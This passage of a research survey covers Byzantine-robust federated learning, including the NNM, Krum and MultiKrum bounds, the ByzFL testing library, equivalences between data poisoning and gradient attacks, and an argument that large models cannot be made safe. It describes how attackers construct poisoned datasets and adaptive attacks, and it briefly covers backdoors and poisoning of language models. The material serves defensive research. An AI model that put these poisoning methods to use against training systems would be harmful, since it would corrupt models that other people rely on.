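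The experiments show gains well beyond that range. In the main test, 17 workers, 4 of them Byzantine, trained on MNIST with momentum. Allouah and colleagues divided the data very unevenly, so a worker might see mostly one or two digits. They compared NNM with bucketing, a method from Jaggi's group that splits the vectors randomly into buckets and averages each bucket before aggregation. The table gives the accuracy of each combination under the most damaging of five attacks. Without attackers, ordinary training reached 98.0 percent.

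| Aggregation rule | Alone | With bucketing | With NNM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors. NNM did not help it against every attack. Mixing lowered its score from 92.0 percent to 81.3 percent against an optimized version of the hidden-bias attack. But a different attack reduced its score without mixing to 57.9 percent, which matters because an operator cannot choose which attack to face.

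Theory predicted these results poorly. The trimmed mean has a κ of the best order, but on its own it fell to 27.5 percent accuracy, about 30 points below the geometric median, whose κ is not of the best order. The lemma also doesn't explain why NNM helped so much when almost a quarter of the workers were Byzantine. Allouah and colleagues suspect that an analysis of average cases would explain the trimmed mean's improvement. Even the best combination in the table was 19 points less accurate than training without attackers. All the figures are the highest accuracy reached during a run, which an operator could identify only with trustworthy test data.

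On CIFAR-10, they reduced the number of attackers to 2 out of 17 and left out the most uneven division of the data because the task was already harder. Under the hidden-bias attack with moderately uneven data, bucketing followed by either median ended near 10 percent accuracy, no better than guessing among ten classes. With nearly even data, bucketing with the geometric median barely reached 30 percent. NNM did much better in both settings. The false-label attack was far weaker, and under it every NNM combination almost matched training without attackers when the data was nearly even.

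NNM needs about n²d operations, the same order as Krum, so it adds little computation for a server that already calculates the distance between every pair of vectors.

### How robust are Krum and MultiKrum?

Engineers usually prefer MultiKrum, which averages the m best-scoring vectors, to Krum. The laboratory's 2019 proof for MultiKrum covered only the older (α, f)-resilience. Nobody had shown that MultiKrum has a finite κ until February 2026, when Bareilles and colleagues, including El Mhamdi, proved it in a paper for the machine learning conference ICLR.

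They also made the coefficient itself more precise. Under the 2023 definition, a rule that is robust with κ = 2 is also robust with κ = 3 or 300, so two published coefficients may differ only because one proof was more careful. Bareilles and colleagues define κ* as the smallest value that works, which gives each rule a single number, and then bound it from both sides. With 20 workers, 4 of them Byzantine, the bounds are:

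| Rule | κ* is at least | κ* is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Any rule | 0.33 | no general limit |
| Krum | 1.29 | 7.77 |
| MultiKrum, m = n − f | 1.33 | 4.43 |

The lower bounds come from simple examples. In the Krum example, nine workers send 1 and eleven send 0, and four of the eleven are Byzantine. Krum returns 0, while the honest average is 9/16, so the squared error is 1.29 times the honest variance. In the MultiKrum example, four honest workers send −1, twelve honest workers send 0, and four Byzantine workers send a value just below 1. The Byzantine values are slightly closer to the zeros than the −1s are, so MultiKrum discards the four −1s and keeps all four Byzantine values. It returns about 0.25, while the honest average is −0.25.

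*Fixing by Mixing* had called its own analysis of Krum and other rules tight. For these 20 workers, its upper bound for Krum was 8 and its only lower bound was the general one, 0.33, so the new paper improved the upper bound slightly and the lower bound by a factor of almost four. The gap between the upper and lower bounds is still wide. The ranges for Krum and MultiKrum overlap, so the bounds do not prove that MultiKrum is more robust, although its guarantee is better. Bareilles and colleagues leave open the exact coefficients of the geometric median, the trimmed mean and the coordinate-wise median.

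These guarantees are still weak in absolute terms. With Krum's value of 7.77, the convergence bound allows the squared gradient norm to stay as high as 31G², and with MultiKrum's 4.43, about 18G². A rule that reached the lower bound of 0.33 would guarantee at most 1.3G².

### The textbook

The laboratory first organized its field in a 2023 survey, *Byzantine Machine Learning: A Primer*, by Guerraoui, Gupta and Pinot. They judged a method by its breakdown point (the share of Byzantine workers at which it fails), its robustness, and its gradient complexity (the number of gradients the workers must compute). They complained that the literature had no unified structure and that general understanding of its principles "remains poor".

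The same three researchers' textbook, about 170 pages long, followed from Springer in April 2024. Its full title is *Robust Machine Learning: Distributed Methods for Safe AI*, and its six chapters are:

1. Context & Motivation
2. Basics of Machine Learning
3. Federated Machine Learning
4. Fundamentals of Robust Machine Learning
5. Optimal Robustness
6. Practical Robustness

In federated learning, the participants keep their own data during training. The fourth chapter replaces the server's average with a robust rule, formally defines what makes one rule more robust than another, and bounds the training error when a minority of participants are adversarial.

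In *Robust Machine Learning* (2024), Guerraoui, Gupta and Pinot promise to explain the subject "in simple terms" and to teach readers to design their own robust algorithms. The early chapters cover ordinary machine learning, so a student can start without knowing the field, but the proofs require calculus, linear algebra and probability. No journal appears to have reviewed the book.

Two of its authors, Pinot and Gupta, gave a tutorial in October 2023 that follows a similar path and states its assumptions explicitly. Besides a smooth loss, they assume Polyak's inequality, ‖∇L(θ)‖² ≥ 2μ(L(θ) − L*), where L* is the lowest possible loss and μ is a positive constant. A small gradient then implies a loss close to the minimum, so training cannot get stuck at a useless model. Neural networks need not satisfy this inequality, as the single-coordinate attack on Krum showed. *Fixing by Mixing* does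 not make this assumption, so it guarantees only a small gradient.

The second half of the tutorial *Robust Distributed Learning* (Gupta and Pinot, 2023) covers the lower bound under heterogeneity, a strategy that is optimal against it, and ways to combine robustness with privacy. The book has no separate chapter on privacy, training without a central server, or language models. "Safe AI" in its subtitle means training that tolerates bad machines and bad data, a much narrower aim than making a model's behavior safe.

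### Testing a rule against its worst attack

The laboratory also worked with Inria, the French computer science institute, to turn its methods into ByzFL, a free Python library (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025, *ByzFL*). The library includes MultiKrum, the medians, the trimmed mean and several newer rules, as well as NNM, bucketing and two forms of clipping as preliminary steps. A user lists the rules, the attacks, the number of Byzantine workers and the degree of heterogeneity in one configuration file, and the library runs every combination.

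One of its sample programs shows how much error can remain even when a defence works. Three honest workers send the vectors (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7, 8, 9), whose average is (4, 5, 6). The Byzantine worker sends the negative of that average, (-4, -5, -6). The trimmed mean returns (2.5, 3.5, 4.5), which points in a reasonable direction but is 1.5 too low in every coordinate.

Some of the simulated attackers adapt to the defence. For both 2019 attacks, the library can try a range of strengths and use the one that moves the rule's output furthest from the honest average. A fixed strength might work well against one rule but poorly against another, making the second look more robust than it is.

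ByzFL scores each rule by its worst result. It trains a model under each attack on the user's list, records the highest test accuracy in each run and reports the lowest of those figures. González and colleagues chose this method because a rule often does well against the attack its designers had in mind and badly against others. In their demonstration with ten honest and two Byzantine workers, each with very different data, the trimmed mean held up against the optimized hidden-bias attack but did poorly against two others. An average over the three attacks would have partly concealed that weakness, which a real attacker would look for.

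In *Trustworthy AI without trusted data*, an EPFL article about the ByzFL library, Guerraoui said that the library tests whether a system is robust against attacks unknown in advance. But the score covers only the attacks the user lists, so a new attack can always lower it.

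## Data poisoning and the claim that large models cannot be made safe

Most of the attacks described so far require someone to take over a worker and change the messages it sends. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2022) argues that such attacks are unrealistic in federated learning in practice, and that corrupted data is the threat worth studying. It also finds that plain averaging is quite robust in production systems. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that fewer than 0.1 percent of the workers in that study were poisoned.

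If the objection is right, much of the laboratory's work defends against an attacker who hardly exists. The laboratory replied with two theorems.

### Turning a gradient attack into bad data

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, studied personalized learning, in which each user n has a personal model θₙ and the server keeps a global model ρ. Training minimizes

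Σₙ Lₙ(θₙ, Dₙ) + λ Σₙ ‖ρ − θₙ‖².

Here Lₙ measures how badly the personal model fits the user's data Dₙ. The second sum, the regularization, pulls the personal models and the global model together with strength λ. In each round, every user reports the gradient 2λ(ρ − θₙ), and the server moves ρ against the sum of these reports.

A gradient attack can bring the global model to a chosen target if and only if some poisoned dataset can bring it as close to that target as the attacker likes. This theorem holds under four conditions. Each Lₙ must be convex, or bowl-shaped, so that training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. The learning rate must be constant, and the attacker's false gradients must converge to a limit. Any user who supplies enough honest data must also end up with the personal model they want, whatever data the others supply. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that linear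 and logistic regression satisfy this last condition.

One direction is easy, since poisoned data produces gradients. The other goes through a false personal model:

1. Suppose the attacker's gradients settle at g and the global model settles at ρ.
2. The personal model θ = ρ − g/(2λ) produces exactly the gradient g at that point. An attacker who always uses this θ therefore holds the global model in the same place.
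3. The attacker labels a large dataset with the answers that θ would give. Ordinary training on this dataset recovers approximately θ, so the attacker no longer has to break the procedure.

Suppose four honest users have enough data to fix their one-parameter models at 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5. The global model is then the average of all the personal models. A fifth user who wants the global model to be −1.15 needs a personal model of −10.35, the same number that a Byzantine worker had to send to reverse the honest average. If the model predicts y = θx, the fifth user can produce this personal model by supplying examples in which y = −10.35x.

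In the main experiment, ten honest users held 6,000 MNIST images each. The attacker wanted the global model to classify every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on, with 9 becoming 0. A gradient attack achieved this, and Farhadkhani and colleagues then converted it into a poisoned dataset. The dataset had the same effect with only 2,000 artificial images, against 60,000 honest ones.

Removing the square from the regularization penalty stopped the gradient attack. With the penalty λ‖ρ − θₙ‖, no user's gradient can be longer than λ, however extreme their personal model is. In the five-user example, the global model becomes the median of the personal models, 1.0, so the value −10.35 does little harm. With many parameters, the same penalty gives the geometric median.

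The theorem addresses only part of the objection. It shows that bad data can do what forged gradients can do, but the attacker in the experiment was one of eleven users, far more than 0.1 percent. Some of the artificial images had pixel values outside the valid range, and a version with valid pixels needed considerably more data. The theorem also does not cover deep neural networks, because a user has no single preferred model. Swapping neurons changes the parameters without changing what the network computes. Farhadkhani and colleagues suggest that the theory still applies when users train only the last layer, provided that the attacker can create inputs with any internal representation.

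### Whether Byzantine defences are excessive

The equivalence theorem assumes a server that simply adds up the gradients, so it does not cover Krum or the trimmed mean. Two years later Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, asked whether such rules are "overkill" when the real danger is bad data. They allow an attacker to corrupt all the data of f workers out of n, and also b of the m examples that each remaining worker holds. Up to constant factors, the lowest excess loss that any method can guarantee is

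(f/n) · ζ²/μ + (b/m) · σ²/μ.

The excess loss is the amount by which the honest workers' average loss stays above its minimum. The symbols have these meanings:

- ζ² bounds the heterogeneity between honest workers, like G² in the earlier theory.
- σ² bounds how much the gradients of single examples vary within one honest worker's data.
- μ is the constant in Polyak's inequality. The larger it is, the closer a small gradient guarantees the loss to be to its minimum.

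Corrupting all the data of a tenth of the workers thus adds an error of about 0.1ζ²/μ, while corrupting a tenth of every worker's data adds about 0.1σ²/μ, with the same number of bad examples. If hospitals treat very different patients, ζ is large and an attacker does more damage by taking over whole hospitals. If they all draw patients from the same population, ζ is zero. Corrupting whole hospitals then only slows training, but scattered bad examples still leave a lasting error.

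Like the earlier bounds, the lower limit arises because a server cannot tell corrupted workers from honest ones with unusual data. Workers with poisoned data can create this ambiguity while following the procedure, so the limit applies to data poisoning as well as Byzantine attacks.

Farhadkhani and colleagues then proved that the trimmed mean with momentum reaches an error of the same order even against Byzantine workers. A defence designed only for poisoning can therefore improve on this worst-case guarantee by at most a constant factor.

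But that factor could be large. With exact gradients and a tenth of the workers corrupted, the proven lower bound is about 0.028ζ²/μ, while the guarantee for the trimmed mean is about 2.5ζ²/μ, some 90 times higher. Protecting against scattered bad examples also takes a lot of computation, because in every round each worker must calculate a separate gradient for every example it holds and trim the extreme values before reporting to the server.

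The result assumes Polyak's inequality, which neural networks may not satisfy, and an attacker who wants to raise the overall loss. It does not cover backdoors, which may leave the overall loss almost unchanged.

### A Byzantine worker can react to the data

Generalization error is the difference between a model's loss on new data and its loss on its training data. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) proved that Byzantine workers can increase this error more than poisoned workers can. Nirupam Gupta, one of the four researchers, also worked on the 2024 paper.

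Researchers measured how much a model's loss on any example can change when someone replaces a single honest training example. A model that is very sensitive to one example may have learned details that do not carry over to new data. The analysis covers convex losses and the SMEA rule, which averages the n − f gradients that agree best with each other, where n is the number of workers and f the number of bad ones. Poisoned workers add a term of order f/(n − f) to the sensitivity. Byzantine workers add a term of at least order √(f/(n − 2f)) when they make up at least a third of the total. Ignoring constants, with five bad workers out of 15, these terms are 0.5 for poisoning and 1 for Byzantine attacks. With seven bad workers, they are about 0.9 and 2.6.

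The gap arises because a Byzantine worker can watch training and change its behavior. In the proof, the attackers wait for a tiny change in the messages that reveals that one honest example is different, then push the model in another direction. A poisoned worker must fix its dataset before training starts, and its gradients can change only as smoothly as the loss function allows.

When fewer than a third of the workers are attackers, the evidence for a gap between Byzantine attacks and data poisoning is numerical. In a one-parameter simulation with 15 workers, the Byzantine attack did more damage than the worst possible poisoning for every number of attackers from one to seven. Boudou and colleagues leave open whether the gap is more than a constant factor when the share of attackers is below one third.

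This does not contradict the 2024 theorem, which concerns how close training gets to the lowest loss and assumes that honest workers draw fresh examples in every round. Boudou and colleagues instead assume fixed datasets, such as a hospital's existing archive. Byzantine defences can therefore be the right defence against poisoning even though Byzantine attackers are more dangerous.

Because of this difference, Boudou and colleagues recommend zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that could let a worker show that its update came from a dataset it had committed to earlier, without revealing the data. This would restrict a Byzantine worker to poisoning, but the server would still need a robust rule against the bad data.

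### When plain averaging does better

Some poisoning attacks are much weaker than the worst case. In label poisoning, the attacker changes only the labels on training examples, as when email users mark spam as legitimate. Peng and colleagues proved that averaging has a better error bound under label poisoning than several leading robust rules if honest workers' data differs enough. The bound is also of the best possible order, whatever fraction of the workers is poisoned.

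The main assumption is that a poisoned worker's gradient lies within some distance A of the honest average. If a fraction δ of the workers is poisoned, they can move the ordinary average by at most δA. In the running example δ is one fifth, so the value 0.92 caused only a fifth as much error in the average as it did in Krum, which selected that value.

Robust rules have trouble here because an honest worker's gradient can resemble an attack when its data is unusual. Let ξ be the largest distance between an honest worker's gradient and the honest average. The error bound for the trimmed mean is proportional to ξ · δ/(1 − 2δ), which becomes very large as δ approaches one half. When the data is varied enough, A and ξ are of the same order, and averaging has the better bound.

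*Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the result to networks without a server, where each machine averages its model with its neighbors' models. In one test, ten machines each held images of a single MNIST digit, and one of the machines had false labels. A weighted average did well on both networks tested, and on one of them it clearly outperformed five robust rules.

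Peng and colleagues explain the apparent contradiction between these findings and the 2024 theorem by noting that the theorem lets poisoned data cause unlimited disturbance, while they assume a limit, A. Which assumption fits depends on what an attacker can change. If scans come straight from a hospital's machines and only the typed diagnoses can be wrong, averaging may be the better choice. If an attacker can also replace the scans, the limit may not hold, and a single worker could again ruin the average.

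### The case against large models

*On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022, revised 2023) makes the much broader claim that no large model trained on ordinary people's data can be both highly accurate and secure, meaning that it resists poisoning and protects users' privacy.

They estimate that all the world's books contain about 10¹³ words. A billion people who each write 300 words a day produce 10¹⁵ in a decade, so developers have a strong incentive to use what people write online. Social media conversations made up half of the training data for Google's Pathways Language Model, and books only 13 percent. Much of this online material has no verified author, and Facebook alone removed around 6 billion fake accounts in 2019.

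Honest users also disagree. People complete a sentence about the greatest tennis player of all time with different names, and collecting more sentences will not make them agree. This disagreement matters to the argument because El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept that training can be made secure when most users are honest and all honest data comes from the same source.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues next turn to memorization, citing evidence that models are most accurate when they are large enough to fit their training data exactly. They argue that using a smaller model to reduce the risk would also reduce accuracy.

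They then compare training with estimating an average. Each training step averages vectors that depend on users' data. In one simple learning problem, where the loss is the sum of ‖θ − xₙ‖² over all users, the best model is the average of the vectors xₙ. A method that could solve every learning problem securely must therefore also estimate averages securely.

That task has known limits. Suppose each of N users supplies a vector of length at most Δ, and f of the users are malicious. If N − f vectors are at one extreme and f at the opposite one, the server again cannot determine whether the smaller group is honest. The two possible honest averages are 2fΔ/(N − f) apart, so any answer is wrong by at least fΔ/(N − f) in one of the cases. El-Mhamdi and colleagues consider a model with 10¹² parameters and one malicious user in every thousand. If Δ is about the square root of the number of parameters,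 no method can guarantee a squared error below about a million.

A similar bound applies to differential privacy, the requirement that removing any one user's data should barely change the probability of any result. The squared error under this requirement grows roughly as d²/N², where d is the number of parameters and N is the number of users. El-Mhamdi and colleagues conclude that accuracy would require far more users than parameters, which is impossible for a model with trillions of parameters.

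They also argue that the usual repairs, such as fine-tuning on better data, written instructions to the model and testing by humans, may reduce harm but do not guarantee safety. They conclude that large models "are bound to be dangerous" and call for a moratorium on large-scale deployment and commercialization. They want regulators to presume that a model breaks the law until its developer proves otherwise. They also recommend verifying the identity of data providers and building public datasets of human judgments. Hoang's Tournesol project collects such judgments.

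### From the bounds to real language models

The lower bound is correct, but the error of a million is less alarming than it looks because it is a squared error. With 10¹² parameters, Δ is a million, and a squared error of one million has a length of a thousand, or 0.1 percent of Δ. Spread evenly, it would shift each entry by about 0.001, when a typical entry has a size of about 1. The privacy bound is also less alarming than it looks. With a billion users, its squared error is also about a millionth of Δ² before logarithmic terms reduce it further, although stricter privacy settings raise it.

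An error that is small relative to Δ can still matter. If users' gradients point in very different directions, they mostly cancel, and the honest average may itself be no longer than a thousand. The attacker could then control the step. People write differently, but to find out whether this happens, someone would have to measure how much users' gradients differ while a real language model is training.

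The comparison with averages is weaker than the bound itself. It rules out a method that is secure for every learning problem, but a particular problem such as language modelling might be easier. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite the equivalence theorem to connect gradient attacks with poisoned data, but the theorem requires convex losses, and the losses used to train language models are not convex. The proof also assumes that the server cannot tell honest users from malicious ones. A developer who filters text, gives more weight to known sources or checks the model against trusted examples has information that this server lacks. The theorem therefore doesn't show that these measures must fail, although they may.

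Distance from the honest average is also a poor measure of safety. El-Mhamdi and colleagues themselves point out that many real people write hate speech and misinformation, so a model that matched the honest average could still be harmful. A backdoor might also change a model's answer to one rare phrase and leave almost all its other answers unchanged.

More recent evidence does support their concern about unverified data. Bareilles and colleagues, in a paper on MultiKrum, cite a 2025 study as showing that a nearly constant number of samples is enough to poison a large language model. If the number an attacker needs hardly grows with the model and its training data, adding honest text offers little protection.

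The impossibility theorem does not predict the 2025 result. For a model of a given size and a fixed number of malicious users, the theorem's lower bound shrinks toward zero as honest users join. The 2025 result is therefore a separate reason for concern, and in one respect a stronger one, because an attacker would not need to control a fixed share of the data. But it shows only that particular models were vulnerable, not whether better filtering or training could protect them.
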